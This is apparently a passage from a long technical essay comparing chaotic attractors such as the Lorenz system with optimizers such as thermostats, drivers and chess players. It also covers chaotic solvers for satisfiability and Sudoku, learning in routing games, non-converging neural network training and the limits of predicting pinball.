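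Attractors and optimizers also both depend on leaving some variables out of the description. The Lorenz equations shrink volumes of state space only because they omit the molecules that receive the fluid's lost energy as heat, and the laws of motion for individual molecules cause no such shrinking. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people, who care more about what they plan to change than about the waste heat from their brains. If they cared equally about everything, the second law of thermodynamics, by which the disorder of a closed system does not decrease, would make optimization impossible. So a forecast of where an attractor or optimizer will lead covers only some of the variables.

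### The Lorenz system under Flint's definition

There is a case for counting the Lorenz system as an optimizing system. Almost every starting state leads to a set of zero volume, so no target could be smaller relative to its basin. Kicking the state off the attractor has almost no lasting effect on its distance from the attractor. The state never stops moving, but Flint allows a system to keep moving forever within its target. He also allows disturbances to change which target state the system reaches. For example, a tree that loses a branch grows into a different shape but still reaches full size.

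Flint's example of billiard balls bouncing around a table counts against the comparison. If someone moves one ball, the balls come to rest in different places, so he concludes that the table is not an optimizing system. A kick to the Lorenz system likewise changes where the state will be at time 50.

But this argument applies a stricter standard to the billiard table than to the tree. The state of the table includes the speeds of the balls, and the states in which every ball is at rest are a tiny fraction of all possible states. With friction, the balls always come to rest, whatever their starting state and however they are disturbed. Flint's own definition therefore includes the billiard table as well as the Lorenz system, unless a further rule limits which sets count as targets.

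Flint also wonders whether chaos conflicts with robustness. Mathematicians usually require a model's solutions to change continuously with the starting state, which Flint describes as behaviour that is "not too chaotic". The Lorenz system is chaotic but meets this requirement. Over any fixed time, two solutions stay as close as one likes if they start close enough together. No nonzero starting distance is small enough for all times, which makes the path hard to forecast but doesn't affect whether the state returns to the attractor.

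*Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the problem, notes that there is no accepted formal definition and that most attempts would classify any trajectory heading for an attractor as optimizing. The group accepts this and regards agents as the more interesting class of optimizers. A reviewer of Flint's essay complained that its definition of optimization is not especially novel, since it amounts to the definition of an attractor, and that its value depends on its applications.

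Philosophers of biology faced the same difficulty decades earlier. As Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Ernest Nagel gave two marks of a goal-directed system. It can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and it keeps moving towards the goal despite disturbances. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has both, but Nagel thought it should not count as goal-directed. To exclude processes that follow from simple physical law, he added a third requirement, "orthogonality", which Okasha calls somewhat obscure.

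Heylighen's condition also excludes the marble, because a marble at rest needs no energy to stay there. But it does not obviously exclude the Lorenz system, in which the fluid turns only while it is heated from below. The definitions therefore don't settle whether a chaotic attractor is an optimizer, and comparing the forecasts for each is more useful.

### The pinball

In the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader was unimpressed that Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's win without predicting his moves. The reader wrote that nobody can easily calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole, even though gravity isn't intelligent.

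Several replies attributed the intelligence to an agent, perhaps the designer who tuned the pinball machine so that games last about the right time. That may be true of pinball machines, but nobody designed the valley that a stone rolls into. Another reply was that water never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later, whereas a chess player will sacrifice a queen to win. This is a real difference in what the two can overcome, but it does not explain why both results are predictable.

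A third commenter argued that we do predict the pinball's path, but so quickly that we don't notice. We expect the ball to move down from nearly every place it can reach until it can go no lower. If a designer raised the hole or put a barrier around it, we would imagine the ball's possible paths and conclude that it would stop somewhere else.

The best reply proposed testing whether the odds of each step are enough to predict the outcome. If you know the odds of each bounce, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom without considering where it is "supposed" to go. Knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict that he will win, because you also need to know that he is trying to.

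Suppose a pinball board has 20 rows of pins, and each pin sends the ball left or right with equal probability. The ball has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible paths, and all of them end at the bottom. A driver who tosses a coin at each of 20 turns has just as many possible routes, but most of them miss the airport. A passenger can be certain of reaching the airport only because the driver chooses turns that lead there, whereas we can predict that the ball will reach the bottom whichever way it bounces.

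By this test, the Lorenz system is like the pinball. We can show that the ball of radius 40 traps every trajectory using only the direction of motion at each point. In his proof, Tucker likewise considered one trip around a wing at a time.

A thermostat is harder to classify. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the heater runs half the time, and so models it as switching on and off at random in that proportion. In the room of the previous section, which loses 100 watts for every degree of difference from outside, this random heater would keep the average at 20 °C when it was 5 °C outdoors, but at only 10 °C when it was −5 °C. If the forecaster instead knows that the heater runs whenever the room is below 20 °C, reasoning step by step is enough, as with the pinball. The thermostat differs from Kasparov here because its whole rule can be stated in one sentence. The test therefore depends partly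 on how much the forecaster knows about each step.

### Forecasting from the rule or from the goal

A forecaster can predict a room's temperature by solving the equation for heat loss and heating, or by reading "20 °C" on the dial and trusting that the thermostat works. The Lorenz system has no goal to read, so the forecaster has to use its equations. For a driver or a grandmaster, the only practical method is to predict from the goal.

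Kasparov's brain obeys physical laws, so dynamics govern his moves as well as the path of a chaotic system. Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing what makes a process goal-directed with how an observer can tell that it is. Similarly, a forecast from a goal is evidence about which description an observer can use, but it does not prove that no description in terms of physical causes exists.

The difference still matters when the details of the system change. If the driver moves to another city he knows, the streets are all different, but we can still predict that he will reach the airport. A forecast of the Lorenz attractor is derived from its equations, so a forecaster given different equations would have to start again.

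An optimizer's goal is easy to misjudge. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light show that they respond to light intensity, although the evolutionary benefit is probably something that goes with it, such as avoiding predators. Someone who thought their goal was to avoid predators would predict their depth correctly every day until an experimenter introduced artificial light. Someone forecasting a Lorenz system can have the wrong equations but cannot make this mistake, because the system has no goal to misjudge.

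*Defining optimization* notes that one can always describe a trajectory as optimizing for exactly the outcome it reached. A forecast based on a goal is therefore informative only if the forecaster names the goal before the outcome is known.

A forecaster can also rely only on a system's past behavior, without using its rule or its goal. Chess ratings, for example, are based on past results, and someone who has watched a Lorenz simulation for a while can sketch its two wings. So a successful forecast does not by itself show whether the system has a goal.

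### What an exact copy would settle

A forecaster can predict a chess program's next move by running an exact copy on the same kind of computer from the same position, provided the program uses no random numbers and always searches to the same depth. Before that, the forecaster had lacked only computing power, as with Deep Blue.

If a layer of fluid really followed the Lorenz equations, an exact copy of the equations would help a forecaster much less. The forecaster would still have to measure the starting state, and an error of one part in a million would spoil the forecast after about 15 time units.

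The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because copying a program also copies its memory. A copy of a Lorenz simulation with the same stored starting numbers reproduces the original run digit for digit to time 1,000 and beyond, even though both soon diverge from the true solution. Nobody can copy a human grandmaster exactly. Whether a copy can be used to predict the path therefore depends first on whether one can read the system's state exactly, which is possible for a computer but not for a fluid or a brain.

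The paths of chaotic systems and strong optimizers are hard to predict for partly different reasons. A chess position can be seen exactly, but a spectator who calculates further may predict the next move much better than another who sees the same board. Two forecasters with the same rough measurement of a chaotic fluid will lose track of its path at about the same time, however powerful their computers are.

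The driver and the thermostat lie in between. The passenger could remove most of the uncertainty about the turns by asking the driver for the route. A copy of the thermostat would hardly help predict the heater's schedule, because the schedule depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

### Arriving and never arriving

The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process has an endpoint and stops when it gets there. This describes the drive and the chess game, as well as the pinball, which stops when it falls into the hole. The Lorenz system never stops. Its state is on the attractor at time 5 million just as it is at time 50, and we can know this without knowing how often the state visits each part of the attractor.

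The thermostat never stops either. Suppose its heater switches on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, warming the room by one degree takes a million joules, and it is 5 °C outside. The heater then alternates between about 11 minutes on and about 11 minutes off. If the weather stays constant, this is a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach, and even its path is predictable.

Endless motion is easy to confuse with attraction. Flint rightly says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push, but he later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle. The orbit is not a limit cycle, because it does not draw in nearby orbits.

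Some optimizers have a direction but no fixed destination. Flint gives the example of a person who works to make money, and observes that the bank balance has no upper limit. A forecaster can say that the balance will probably rise, but cannot name a set of states where it will settle. The attractors discussed so far are bounded, so they have no equivalent of this open-ended growth.

Whether a system stops is therefore a poor guide to whether it optimizes. The thermostat and the Lorenz system both keep running, and the pinball and the chess player both stop, but only the thermostat and the chess player optimize.

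### Obstacles that were not there before

Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot that is supposed to get it to the bottom. The ball alone recovers from a push but stops at a barrier placed across the slope, while the robot can lift it over. He places the two systems on a scale, because the ball alone is already robust to some kinds of disturbance and the robot makes the system robust to more.

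The reviewer of his essay objected that the phrase about disturbances is redundant, since a disturbance that leaves the state inside the basin cannot prevent it from reaching the attractor. That is true of a push, but a barrier is part of the state only if the state space includes the possible positions of barriers. In this larger space, the plain ball's basin excludes all the states in which a barrier blocks the way, while the basin of the ball and robot together includes many of them. So the phrase is redundant only after someone has decided what may vary, and the robot's advantage is that it enlarges the basin in the larger space.

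In the Lorenz system, the equivalent of a new obstacle would be a change in the equations. The attractor survives small changes. But if the heating constant ρ falls from 28 to 10, almost every trajectory settles into steady turning at x = 4.9 or x = −4.9. Nothing in the system then acts to restore the attractor's two wings.

The thermostat can compensate for some changes, but not for problems that its sensor does not detect. If someone opens a window and the room starts to lose 200 watts per degree instead of 100, the heater can still just keep the room at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, by running all the time. But if someone puts a hot lamp beside the sensor, the heater stays off and the room gets cold.

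A driver can drive around an obstacle. On the street grid, a closed block adds at most two blocks to the trip, even if the driver discovers the closure only on reaching it and has no eastward blocks left to drive. The chess player has the hardest case, because the opponent creates new obstacles at every move. The forecast that a grandmaster will win already includes this difficulty.

The reviewer thought Flint's definition lacked an essential requirement, the ability to steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one you are in. An agent, in the reviewer's account, has this ability and combines optimization with learning. Without that requirement, the definition groups bacteria that spread an infection and runaway global warming with a robot that pursues a goal, although these dangers call for very different solutions.

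### A small change that moves the destination

A tiny change to the state of the Lorenz system puts it on a different path to the same attractor, but a tiny change to the robot can change where it takes the ball. Flint observes that if someone alters a few of the robot's memory cells, it will carry the ball to the top of the valley as reliably as it used to carry it to the bottom. He calls this property retargetability. A plain ball lacks it because no microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else. A tree is an intermediate case, since changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells.

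The other optimizers can be retargeted too. Someone can turn the thermostat's dial from 20 to 18 °C, and a phone call can send the driver to the railway station. A bribe might persuade a grandmaster to lose, and the loss would then be as predictable as the win was.

A system can be sensitive to its starting state without being retargetable, however. Sommerer's particle system has riddled basins, so an immeasurably small change in the starting state can send the particle to the other attractor. But that change affects only one run, and the next nearby start may lead to either attractor. Changing the robot's stored goal redirects a whole basin, so the ball ends up at the top wherever it starts.

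In the state space that includes the robot's memory, each possible goal has its own basin, and changing the goal moves the system from one basin to another. The robot corrects the ball's position, but it does not correct its own stored goal unless someone has built it to. The stored goal can therefore drift or change without resistance, while the rest of the system remains very robust. Flint also notes that the robot adds new ways to fail, since flipping a single critical bit may disable it.

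An observer who has watched an optimizer reach the same destination a thousand times still needs a reason to think its target has not changed. We have such a reason for the Lorenz system because of Tucker's proof, but not for the logistic map, because it has periodic windows.

### How narrow a destination has to be

Predicting the result without the steps is easy if the result includes nearly every possible state. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* claimed that nature optimizes because it maximizes entropy, and that this is why water runs downhill and pinballs fall into their holes. Another replied that this was like being 99.9999% sure that an outcome will fall in a class containing 99.9999% of all states, which amounts to knowing nothing.

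Flint reaches a similar conclusion about the universe as a whole. It is heading for maximum disorder, but nearly all its possible states are at or near maximum disorder. The target fills almost the entire basin, so the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. He doesn't count a bottle cap as an optimizing system for a related reason. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but the water starts there, so the system doesn't move from a larger set of states to a smaller one. If a molecule gets out, the cap does not bring it back.

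The information in a sure forecast depends on how probable the outcome was without it. If that probability is q, the forecast gives log₂(1/q) bits. The entropy forecast gives about 1.4 millionths of a bit. The trapping region of the logistic map at r = 3.8 covers 77% of the interval, so a sure forecast that the state will end up there gives 0.38 bits. If a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely between two equal chess players, a sure forecast of a win gives 1.6 bits, however many final positions count as wins. A sure forecast of reaching the airport gives 2.5 bits, compared with the driver who tosses coins.

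The calculation gives odd results for the Lorenz system, where a volume of starting states shrinks by a factor of about 860,000 in each time unit. This shrinkage scores 19.7 bits per time unit, so within one unit the modeled layer of fluid scores several times higher than the grandmaster. Adding an unrelated fourth variable w with the rule dw/dt = −100w raises the score by another 144 bits per time unit, but we learn only that w is close to zero.

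Volume counts every direction in state space equally, so it doesn't measure how much the attractor helps answer a particular question. Knowing the attractor gives no information about which wing the state will be on at time 50, but it is enough to determine whether x will ever reach 100.

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization deals with part of this problem. It measures how improbable it would be, without optimization, to get an outcome that the agent ranks at least as high as the actual one. The agent's preferences determine which differences between outcomes count, so the exact square on which a chess game ends doesn't add to the player's measured optimization. An attractor has no such ranking, so the forecaster has to supply one.

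### What more strength does

A larger Lyapunov exponent makes a chaotic system's path harder to forecast but does not make its destination more predictable, so a strongly chaotic system is not the counterpart of a strong optimizer. For example, doubling the right-hand sides of all three Lorenz equations makes everything happen twice as fast. The largest exponent doubles to 1.81, and the forecast horizon for an initial error of 10⁻⁶ falls from 15.2 time units to 7.6. The attractor stays the same, and a typical trajectory spends the same fraction of its time in each region of it.

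Contraction across the sheets, which has its own exponent of about −14.57, makes the destination forecast sharper at a given time. Contraction can occur without stretching, as in a pendulum with friction. The doubling map only stretches, so it has an unpredictable path and no informative destination.

When an optimizer chooses the best of many options, more search makes its choice harder to predict and, if the options' values have an upper limit, the outcome easier to predict. Similarly, a larger rating advantage in chess makes the result easier to predict, but more strength may not help much with prediction if the opponent improves equally.

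### Freezing one part of the system

In 2022 a writer on AI safety proposed a way to measure optimization that mentions no goals, and tried it on the Lorenz system. The procedure takes three runs. The first is an ordinary run. In the second, the experimenter nudges one variable slightly at the start and lets everything respond. In the third, the experimenter makes the same nudge, but forces one chosen part of the system to repeat exactly what it did in the first run. The score is

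Op = −ln(|gap when the part responds| / |gap when the part repeats itself|)

where each gap is the difference from the first run at some later time. A positive score means that the part's response reduced the effect of the nudge, as one would expect of an optimizer.

The thermostat scores well. Suppose it closes 1% of the gap between the room's temperature and its setting every minute, and the room has no other heat gains or losses. After 100 minutes, a one-degree nudge is still one degree if the heating repeats its first run, but has shrunk to 0.37 degrees if the thermostat responds, which gives a score of 1.0. A thermostat that closes 2% a minute scores 2.0. One already running at full power scores zero, because it would do the same with or without the nudge.

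In the Lorenz system, suppose we nudge y and compare what happens when x responds with what happens when x repeats its original path. With very weak heating, at ρ = 0.8, the score is negative even though every trajectory comes to rest at the origin. Near the origin, the gap in y shrinks as e^(−t) when x repeats its path, but only as e^(−0.185t) when x responds, because the nudge to y moves x, which then passes some of the disturbance back to y. The response of x therefore slows the system's convergence. Convergence of a whole system is thus no evidence that any one part is steering the others.

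At ρ = 28 the author of the test found large, irregular fluctuations with a tendency towards negative scores. The equations explain the tendency. If x repeats its first run, the combined gap in y and z satisfies

½·d(Δy² + Δz²)/dt = −Δy² − (8/3)Δz²

so it always shrinks, at least as fast as e^(−t). If x responds, the gap grows on average as e^(0.906t). A score based on the combined gap therefore falls by at least 1.9 per time unit on average. In this sense the response of x is what makes the system chaotic, whereas the response of the thermostat is what makes the room predictable.

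The measure has defects, some of which its author pointed out. For a nudge to z at ρ = 0.8, the two gaps have opposite signs for a while, so their ratio is negative and has no real logarithm. The formula avoids this by taking the absolute value, but that hides the fact that the response reversed the effect. The score also goes to infinity whenever one of the gaps passes through zero, which happens often in a chaotic system. And the user decides which part to freeze and which variable to nudge. Shrinking the nudge from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ made little difference to the results, so the erratic behaviour at ρ = 28 is probably not an artefact of the nudge's size.

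The table compares the five systems on the six differences.

| | Lorenz system | Pinball | Thermostat | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the destination forecast | Equations | Slope and odds of each bounce | Heating rule, or the setting on the dial | Wish to reach the airport, knowledge of the city | Wish to win, skill |
| What hides the path | Small errors in the starting state | Small errors in the launch | Weather, people in the room | Passenger's ignorance of the route | Forecaster's weaker calculation |
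| Does it stop? | No | Yes, in the hole | No | Yes, at the airport | Yes, when the game ends |
| Response to a new obstacle | None | None | More heating, up to full power | Detour | New plan |
| Small change that moves the destination | None at the standard values | None, as a rule | Turning the dial | A phone call | A reason to lose |
| What sharpens the destination forecast | Faster contraction, not faster stretching | Fewer places to get stuck | More heating power | Better knowledge of the city | Larger rating advantage |

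## Optimizers whose own search is chaotic

Some systems are both chaotic, like the Lorenz system, and optimizers, like the grandmaster. They search for an outcome that scores well, but two searches that start almost identically soon follow different paths. Depending on the system, a forecaster may still be able to predict the destination, its quality or the long-run averages.

### A logic puzzle as a flow

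Satisfiability is the problem of choosing true or false for each of N variables so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition, or clause, names a few variables and a value for each, for example "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and is met if at least one variable has its named value. A proposed answer is quick to check, but there are 2^N possible answers, and in the worst case every known method takes time that grows exponentially with N.

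Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2011), in *Optimization hardness as transient chaos in an analog approach to constraint satisfaction*, turned the search into a set of differential equations. Each variable becomes a number s that can take any value from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each clause gets a penalty K. For the clause above, the penalty is

K = (1/8)(1 − s₁)(1 + s₂)(1 − s₃)

This is 1 when all three variables have the wrong value and 0 as soon as one has the right value. The obvious method is to add up the squares of the penalties and let the state roll downhill on the total. This usually fails because the state gets stuck in a hollow where some clauses are still unsatisfied. The two physicists therefore gave each clause a weight a and let the state roll downhill on

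V = a₁K₁² + a₂K₂² + …

while each weight grows according to da/dt = aK. If a clause's penalty stays at 0.5 for ten time units, its weight grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The unsatisfied clauses come to dominate V, and the hollow that held the state turns into a slope.

Solutions are the only attractors at which the state can come to rest. Solutions that differ only in a variable whose value doesn't matter belong to the same attractor, so each attractor corresponds to one cluster of solutions. Theoretical arguments and simulations indicate that if a solution exists, the solver finds one from almost every starting point.

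With few clauses per variable, trajectories and basin boundaries are smooth. When Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai added clauses to a random formula with 50 variables, going from 3.5 clauses per variable to 4.24, the boundaries became fractal. Random formulas of this type stop having solutions at about 4.26 clauses per variable, so the hardest solvable ones lie just below that. In such a formula, a change that satisfies one clause tends to violate others, and trajectories from nearly identical starting points soon separate.

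The chaos is transient because the state stops at a solution. *Noise resilience of deterministic analog combinatorial optimization solvers* (2025) points out that the program can stop when the state comes to rest. If the formula has no solution, the chaos never ends, and someone watching the solver cannot tell whether the formula is unsolvable or just slow to solve.

So a forecaster who knows that a solution exists can predict that the solver will find one. If there are several solutions, it may be impossible to predict which one the solver will find. For one formula with 30 variables, magnifying the boundary between two basins revealed a third basin there, as in the Wada basins described earlier. Rounding errors can also push a simulated trajectory from one basin into another.

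The time to solve a fixed share of the hard formulas grew roughly as N^1.66, so doubling the number of variables multiplied it by about 3.2. This time is the variable t in the equations, not time on a computer. The weights can grow exponentially, and a computer then has to take extremely small steps to follow the trajectory. The number of steps grew exponentially with N, so the result does not provide a fast computer method for the problem, which is thought to have none.

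### How long a Sudoku takes

In *The Chaos Within Sudoku*, Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2012) applied the solver to puzzles with exactly one solution. Each of the 81 cells gets nine true-or-false variables, one per digit, and the clues fix many of them. An easy puzzle with 34 clues left 126 variables and 717 clauses. Platinum Blonde, reputedly one of the hardest Sudokus, has 21 clues and left 257 variables and 2,085 clauses.

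Because there is only one solution, a forecaster can be sure of the final digit in every cell. The path is harder to predict, because for a given cell of the hard puzzle, the digit the solver favoured at time 20 formed a fractal pattern across the starting states.

To measure how long the solver takes, the two physicists ran it from more than 10,000 random starts per puzzle. The share of runs still searching at time t eventually fell as

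p(t) ∼ e^(−κt)

where κ is the escape rate. This is the constant chance of escape seen in the logistic map just above r = 4. They defined a puzzle's hardness as η = −log₁₀ κ, so one more point on the scale means escape is ten times slower. Platinum Blonde came out hardest, with κ = 0.00026 and η = 3.58.

Even with an exact value of κ, the length of a single run is hard to predict. If the exponential law holds from the start, Platinum Blonde takes about 3,800 time units to solve on average, but 5% of runs finish within 200 and another 5% take more than 11,000. The run illustrated in the paper finished at about 150, and only about one run in 25 would finish that early.

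The scale agrees fairly well with people's ratings. On one website, the puzzles labelled easy, medium, hard and absurd had average values of 0.82, 1.44, 1.78 and 1.81. The number of clues is a worse guide to difficulty, since some puzzles with only 17 or 18 clues were easier than the hardest ones with 21 or 22.

However, η depends on the solver as well as the puzzle. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai caution that complicated motion doesn't prove that a problem is hard, because a program that wandered chaotically through all possible answers would look complicated on an easy puzzle too. *On the Emergence of Ergodic Dynamics in Unique Games* (2024) objects more strongly to the link between chaos and hardness, arguing that every formula without a solution gives a chaotic system, so one can construct counterexamples. This objection doesn't apply to the Sudoku results, which compare only solvable puzzles.

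### Lens design

Unlike the solutions of a satisfiability problem, which are all equally good, lens designs vary in quality. Design software adjusts the curvature and spacing of the lenses to reduce a merit function, which measures the errors in the image. This function usually has many local minima, designs that no small change can improve, and some of them are poor.

Many programs use a method called damped least squares. For a single error f that depends on a single variable x, each step changes x by

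−f·f′/(f′² + d)

where f′ is the slope of f and d is the damping. With d = 0, the program jumps to where f would reach zero if its graph were a straight line. The jump can be very long where the slope is small, and damping shortens it.

For example, if f = x³ − x, then f² has three minima, at −1, 0 and 1. Without damping, starting at 0.44 leads to 0, 0.45 to −1, 0.46 to 1, and 0.47 to −1. With d = 1, all four starts lead to 0, the bottom of the hollow in which they began. But the program then takes 20 steps from 0.44 to get within a millionth of the minimum, compared with 5 without damping.

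Van Turnhout and Bociort (2007), in *Predictability and unpredictability in optical system optimization*, reported the same trade-off in lens design. When they tuned the software only for speed, starting designs that were very close together led to different minima, the basins looked fractal, and some runs were chaotic before settling. More damping removed the fractal regions but slowed the search somewhat. The unpredictability therefore came more from the search method than from the lens. A forecaster could be confident that the program would end at some local minimum, but not that the design would be good.

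Designers can also use the chaos deliberately. *A Systematic Analysis of the Optical Merit Function Landscape* (van Turnhout, 2009) showed that a program with low damping, if allowed to make the design temporarily worse, can cross a low barrier from a poor minimum to a better one. It escapes through a crisis that makes its chaos transient. If a designer runs such a program from many starts and keeps the best result, the quality of the final design can be easier to forecast than that of any single run.

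### Two roads

In games, each player's search changes the problem that the others face. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a large number of drivers who choose between two roads every day. Suppose the roads are identical and the delay on each equals the share of drivers who use it. If a share x takes the first road, the average delay is

x² + (1 − x)²

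At x = 0.5 no driver can gain by switching, so this is the equilibrium. It also gives the lowest average delay, 0.5.

The drivers learn by a standard rule called multiplicative weights, which lowers the probability of choosing a road by a factor that depends on yesterday's delay there. In terms of the log odds L = ln(x/(1 − x)), the rule is

L tomorrow = L today − a(x − b)

where b is the equilibrium share and a combines the number of drivers with how strongly they react. Since everyone reacts to the same jam at once, too many of them may switch. With identical roads, x settles at 0.5 if a is at most 8. Above 8, almost every start leads to a cycle in which the crowd changes roads every day.

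At a = 10.99, the cycle alternates between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9. The average of x is 0.5, its equilibrium value, but the delay averaged over all drivers is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 every day, 64% more than at equilibrium. A driver who took the same road every day would have delays of 0.1 and 0.9 in turn, averaging 0.5. As a grows, the average delay over all drivers approaches 1, twice the optimum. If the delay on a road grows as the p-th power of its traffic, *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that the ratio of average delay to the optimum approaches 2^p, which is 16 for p = 4.

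This alternation is a regular cycle, so even the path is predictable. Chaos requires roads of unequal quality. If 70% of drivers use the first road at equilibrium, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a = 9.5. As a increases further, x follows a cycle of two values, then four, and eventually moves chaotically.

The average share still converges to b, and the proof takes two lines. Adding up the learning rule over T days gives

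average of x − b = (L on the first day − L on the last day)/(aT)

The system has a trapping region that keeps x away from 0 and 1, so L stays bounded and the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/T. This is faster than the 1/√T typical of chaotic averages. The log odds are in effect a running total of past imbalances, and the rule corrects for them whether or not the path is chaotic.

The cost has no such protection. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the average cost, divided by the lowest possible cost, is

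1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b))

where Var(x) is the variance of x over time. In the example above it is 1 + 0.16/0.25 = 1.64. To forecast the cost, one therefore has to know how widely x swings, and for a chaotic path that requires the long-run frequencies. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, obtain such averages from natural measures, which are close relatives of the physical measure. They also prove that if the average share converges to the equilibrium, any cost that curves upwards, as this one does, averages at least its equilibrium value.

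Sometimes the outcome depends on where the drivers start. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under a wider class of learning rules, a stable equilibrium and chaos can exist in the same game. Drivers who start near the equilibrium settle there, while others may never settle. Both groups have the same average share, so a forecaster could not use it to tell them apart.

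The same warning applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) analyses games such as matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. The paper proves that any small region in the space of the players' accumulated payoffs expands exponentially in volume, whereas regions in the Lorenz system shrink. The chaos it proves is therefore in the accumulated payoffs, where no bounded attractor confines it.

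Average play in matching pennies still comes close to equilibrium, but the players' actual probabilities move away from it towards the extremes. Cheung and Piliouras compare this to two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing from one extreme to the other.

Random noise doesn't make the players settle either. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, proved that with noise every player's strategy comes arbitrarily close to a single fixed choice, such as always playing heads, in finite time. Play can settle only at an equilibrium made up of such choices, and matching pennies has none, so its players never settle.

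### Training that never settles

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces its loss, a measure of its errors. Flint's program for finding √2 does the same with one number, x, and its loss is (x² − 2)².

The result depends on the step size, which is set by the constant 0.004 in Flint's program. If the constant is 0.6, the program ends up alternating between about 1.61 and 1.03, on either side of √2. If it is 1, the rule becomes x → 3x − x³. Writing x as 2cos θ turns this into −2cos 3θ, so each step triples the angle and any small error in it. The program then moves chaotically between −2 and 2. The long-run frequencies of its values are known exactly and give an average loss of 2, compared with 0 at √2. So the average loss can be exactly predictable even when the program no longer finds √2.

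*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) also finds chaos at large step sizes in a toy model. It predicts the same for real networks because their loss surfaces are much more irregular, but a toy model can't establish this.

Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) note in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* that the weights of real networks often keep moving for as long as training continues. They trained four copies of VGG16, an image-recognition network, on the same images from different starting weights. The weights followed very different paths, but accuracy on new images settled to the same long-run behaviour in all four.

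On this basis they assumed that each input's average loss over a long run is the same from almost every starting point. They called a training method statistically stable if replacing one training example barely changes these averages, and proved that a sufficiently stable method performs about as well on new data as on its training data. When they deliberately mislabelled up to half of the training images, both their estimates of instability and the errors on new images rose with the share of wrong labels. These estimates are only lower bounds, because nobody can try every training set.

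A steady average loss doesn't show whether the weights have stopped moving. *Description of the Training Process of Neural Networks via Ergodic Theorem* (2025) proposes checking this with a running estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent. It treats persistently negative values as a sign of convergence and values near zero or above as a sign that the weights are still wandering. This test can wrongly indicate convergence. At a step size of 0.6, the √2 program alternates forever, yet its exponent is −0.19. The proposed formula also cannot give a negative value if the loss is completely flat in even one direction, and large networks tend to have many nearly flat directions.

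Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that the destination of training can be less predictable than ordinary chaos would suggest. They studied a network with four weights, trained without randomness on eight data points. Its training dynamics have a chaotic attractor on which the two hidden units are identical, and other attractors compete with it. The basins are riddled, like those of Sommerer's particle. The uncertainty exponent is 0.08, so halving the share of starting points whose destination is uncertain requires specifying the starting weights about 5,800 times more precisely.

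Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 larger networks of several kinds. In the case they examined most closely, the exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten orders of magnitude, so measuring the starting weights more precisely made no detectable difference. They had deliberately corrupted half the labels in that case, but the pattern also appeared without corruption. They describe the results as consistent with riddled basins, and an experiment cannot show more than that because riddling must hold at every scale.

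This is compatible with the steady accuracy of the four VGG16 copies. Two networks that each label 93% of images correctly can still disagree about as many as 14% of them. Accuracy across a whole set of images is easier to forecast than which images a particular network will get wrong. Ly and Gong found that the functions the networks learn, not just the weights, remained hard to reproduce at any precision. That is evidence against the assumption that each input's average loss is the same from almost every start, but it is not decisive, because similar long-run averages could hide differences between individual networks.

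## Optimizers that act on a chaotic world

The searches in the previous section were themselves chaotic. An optimizer can also be orderly but have to act on something chaotic, as a pinball player does. The reader who raised pinball as an objection to Yudkowsky in 2008 was interested in where the ball ends up, which everyone can predict. The player tries to delay the ball's arrival there, and it is much harder to predict how long a very good player could do so.

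### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated how many bounces ahead anyone could plan in a simplified game of pinball. The ball rolls without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from its neighbours. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing among them for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit it at slightly different places, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. Seen from the centre of the disk, the two points of impact are at least d/R apart in angle. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the directions of the two balls after the bounce differ by twice as much. By the time they have covered the 5 cm to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

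2dL/R = 5d

so it grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

Heninger took the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, as the smallest error anyone could achieve in placing the ball. After 12 bounces this error grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk in the centre, a ball that started an atom's width away misses it. Placing the ball more precisely would not help, because quantum mechanics makes its speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

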